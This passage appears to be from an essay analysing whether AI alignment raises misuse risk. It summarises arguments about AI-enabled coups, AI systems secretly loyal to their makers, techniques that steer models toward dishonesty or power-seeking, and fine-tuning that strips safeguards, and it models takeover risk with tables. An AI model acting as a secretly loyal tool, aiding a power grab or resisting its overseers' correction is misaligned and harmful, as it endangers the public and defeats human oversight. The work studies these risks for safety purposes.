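The calculation for corrected aims assumes that alignment leaves the risk of misuse as it was. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that it may increase that risk. They consider AGI in a strong sense, meaning a system that pursues goals and is better than people at virtually all intellectual work. Their argument has six steps:

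1. Such a system would be powerful enough to dominate humanity.
2. If it is aligned, it tries to do what its designers or users want.
3. The people it obeys could therefore use it to dominate everyone else.
4. Some people who control it, or who could gain control of it, would want to do so. They might be users, designers, or a government that coerces the designers.
5. Developers have not found a reliable way to prevent misuse, and there is no compelling reason to expect that they will.
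6. People can't carry out a long and complicated plan with a system that pursues other aims, so alignment makes some kinds of misuse possible.

Anyone who worries about AI taking over should find the claim about power easy to accept, because a system that could overpower humanity for its own ends could also do so for somebody else's. It is less clear that whoever controlled one such system could dominate everyone else, because other groups might have equally capable systems and resist. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that wider access would also give more people the chance to try to dominate others.

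Recent work describes how obedient AI could help people stage coups. Dictators have always needed other people's cooperation, but *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that this would change if AI systems aligned with a dictator's commands could perform the key functions of the state, including those of the army and the police. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that military and political leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them, even in established democracies. The leaders of an AI project could also build systems secretly loyal to them, and a few officials might gain exclusive access to AI with superhuman abilities in weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking.

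The risk that would remain if misalignment were removed depends on whose intentions define alignment. For example, a military robot might secretly obey the head of the company that built it, as he intended but contrary to the intentions of the army that bought it. The robot is already aligned by the company head's standard, so removing misalignment would leave it dangerous. By the army's standard, the secret loyalty is itself misalignment and would be removed.

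*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that AI can concentrate power while behaving as its operators intend, but argues that this alone does not show that a catastrophe would follow. Someone who predicts a catastrophe must also explain how that power becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The coup scenarios supply part of that explanation, since soldiers and officials who might have refused orders would no longer be there to do so. But they don't show how likely such a coup is, or why every later attempt to restore a legitimate government would fail.

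### How alignment techniques could help the wrong people

The sixth step depends on what alignment techniques do in practice, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung examine two groups of them. In *representation engineering*, researchers train a classifier to recognize how a model internally represents something such as honesty. They can then insert that representation to make the model more honest, but they can also insert one that makes it less honest or more inclined to seek power. The method requires access to the model's internals, which only its designers have unless someone steals the model or the designers release it openly.

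The other group trains models using feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers they prefer. Those predictions serve as rewards for training the original model. Direct preference optimization uses the comparisons without training a second model, and constitutional AI gets its feedback from a language model instead of from people.

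Companies use these techniques to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Training for helpfulness and honesty makes a model more useful to everyone, including people with dangerous plans. Training for harmlessness works against this, but users find ways around it, and a small amount of further training can undo it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that a model with too little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous, even if nobody had trained it to be harmless. They also cite the inventors of constitutional AI, who warn that the method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

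They raise a similar concern about *corrigibility*, the property of letting people correct a system's aims. A system that accepts better aims from its developers might also accept worse ones from someone who steals it.

Failing to prevent misuse is different from making it more likely, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung recognize. If a user gets around a model's safeguards, that shows only that aligned models can still be misused. To show that alignment *increased* the risk, we need a reason to think the misuse would have failed with a less aligned model. Training for helpfulness provides such a reason, but nobody has measured the size of the effect, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe their conclusion about AGI as speculative.

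There is already evidence that people in power use alignment techniques for their own purposes. According to Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must refuse. About half concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Ball and Hackemann also describe how Elon Musk changed his company's model, Grok, to reflect his political views, apparently by editing the standing instructions it receives before each conversation.

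These cases support the claim that control over a model's behavior can benefit those who have it while harming others, although censorship is far less severe than a global catastrophe. Ball and Hackemann also consider the objection that governments could censor AI without alignment techniques, for example by banning foreign models. If a government would have done that instead, the censorship is a redundant case.

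### Ten futures that misalignment keeps safe

Misalignment can prevent a catastrophe that alignment would make possible. Suppose a general wants an army of drones loyal only to him, but abandons the idea because the drones don't reliably follow orders. If they did, he would seize power. We can add ten futures of this kind to the 100 catastrophic ones, with all 110 equally likely.

| Type of future | With misaligned systems | With aligned systems | Number |
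|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe needed misalignment | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | 35 |
| Misalignment contributed, but another route existed | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 40 |
| Misalignment took no part | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | 25 |
| Safe only because AI is misaligned | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | 10 |

Aligning the systems prevents 35 catastrophes and enables ten others, so the total falls from 100 to 75. The attributable caseload, or net proportional fall, is 25 percent. The excess fraction is still 35 percent, and the etiologic fraction is still 75 percent. Solving misalignment would therefore reduce the risk by a quarter, even though more than a third of catastrophes happen only because of misalignment.

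The assumption that misalignment never prevents a catastrophe fails here, so the total risks with and without misalignment no longer determine the excess fraction. A survey that asked experts only for those two totals would get the same answers if alignment prevented 25 catastrophes and enabled none.

The net benefit depends on how many futures are safe only because AI is misaligned.

| Catastrophes enabled by alignment | Total after alignment | Attributable caseload |
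|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65 | 35% |
| 10 | 75 | 25% |
| 35 | 100 | 0% |
| 50 | 115 | −15% |

The net benefit is zero when alignment enables as many catastrophes as it prevents, and negative when it enables more. The other two fractions are the same in every row.

Dangerous plots could cancel the benefit of alignment even if they were uncommon. Suppose alignment would otherwise prevent 35 of every 100 catastrophes. If the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, there are 400 safe futures for every 100 catastrophic ones, and alignment would cancel its own benefit by making about 9 percent of the safe futures catastrophic (35 of 400). If the risk is 5 percent, there are 1,900 safe futures, and less than 2 percent would be enough.

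However, an unreliable AI system makes the world safer only when it fails harmlessly or deters the plotters. If the general's drones had ignored him and tried to take power for themselves, that future could already be one of the 75 catastrophes involving misalignment. Alignment would then have replaced one catastrophe with another. Many of the plots that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung fear may belong among the 40 redundant futures, where they limit how many catastrophes alignment can avert but don't add new ones.

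Alignment could also make some of those 40 catastrophes happen sooner. Suppose that in five of them, people with obedient systems would have seized power earlier than the misaligned systems did. In those five, misalignment caused the catastrophe but also delayed it. The total etiologic fraction would still be 75 percent, but the accelerating version, which counts only catastrophes that misalignment made happen earlier, would be 70 percent.

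All these figures treat every catastrophe as equally bad. If each catastrophe that alignment enabled were twice as bad as each one it prevented, the harms would cancel at 17.5 enabled catastrophes instead of 35, and if each were half as bad, they would cancel at 70. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that a takeover by people could plausibly be worse than one by AI, because he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. In a comment on the LessWrong version, a reader replied that several people had already considered the question and concluded that human takeover was probably better in expectation. Davidson's comparison is hard to apply, because a person or AI system that seizes power is unlikely to be typical of its kind.

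### Reducing misalignment without increasing misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think the tradeoff is inescapable. Alignment could mean that a system's aims reflect the interests of everybody with a moral claim, rather than that it obeys a small group. Such a system would have no reason to help some people dominate the rest. If systems like this replaced the misaligned ones and refused to take part in power grabs, they would avert the 35 catastrophes that needed misalignment and close the other route in 30 of the redundant futures. They wouldn't help the general either, so the net fall would be 65 percent.

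Keeping the systems that way would be difficult, because anyone with enough access could use the same techniques to give them different aims. Developers could train a system to resist this, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that an AGI determined to prevent its own misuse would largely succeed. But customers may not want an assistant that resists instructions, and developers who had chosen the wrong aims would find those aims harder to correct.

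A partially aligned system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not well enough to carry out a dictator's plans. Or it might follow harmful instructions in the short term but remain likely to turn against everyone later. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung draw a related distinction between *static* alignment, in which a system's aims match people's current goals, and *dynamic* alignment, in which the aims change as those goals do. A statically aligned system is less useful for a long plot, because it may stop cooperating when the plotters change their goals. It can also become misaligned when people's goals change.

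They consider research on robustness more promising, which tries to keep a system's behavior stable when it receives unusual inputs, including ones that users design to get around its rules. This could make misuse harder without giving anyone a new way to steer the system. They also regard AI control as promising, and propose looking for techniques that reduce the risk of a takeover without giving people precise control over a system's behavior.

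Many social measures could reduce both risks. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest easing the race between developers, requiring independent assessments before release, clarifying who is liable for harm, and checking customers' identities. To prevent coups, Davidson and colleagues recommend auditing systems for secret loyalties, sharing access to the most advanced systems among several parties, and having governments buy AI for critical purposes from more than one supplier. Releasing powerful models openly gives more people the chance to misuse them but makes it harder for a few people to monopolize them.

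The possibility of misuse is therefore not enough reason to abandon alignment. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment techniques could be worth using even if they always increased misuse, depending on how much they increased it and how much they reduced the risk from misalignment. Ball and Hackemann also reject halting alignment research, because misaligned systems can cause serious harm themselves.

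Protection against misuse also makes alignment more valuable. Suppose better governance would stop 60 percent of power grabs, whether or not the systems were aligned. If the systems stayed misaligned, governance would prevent only nine of the 100 catastrophes, because misalignment would still cause a catastrophe in the redundant futures. Alignment alone would reduce the total by 25. Together they would reduce it by 58, which is 24 more than the sum of their separate effects, because governance would prevent the power grab in 18 of the redundant futures and stop six of the ten power grabs that alignment would make possible.
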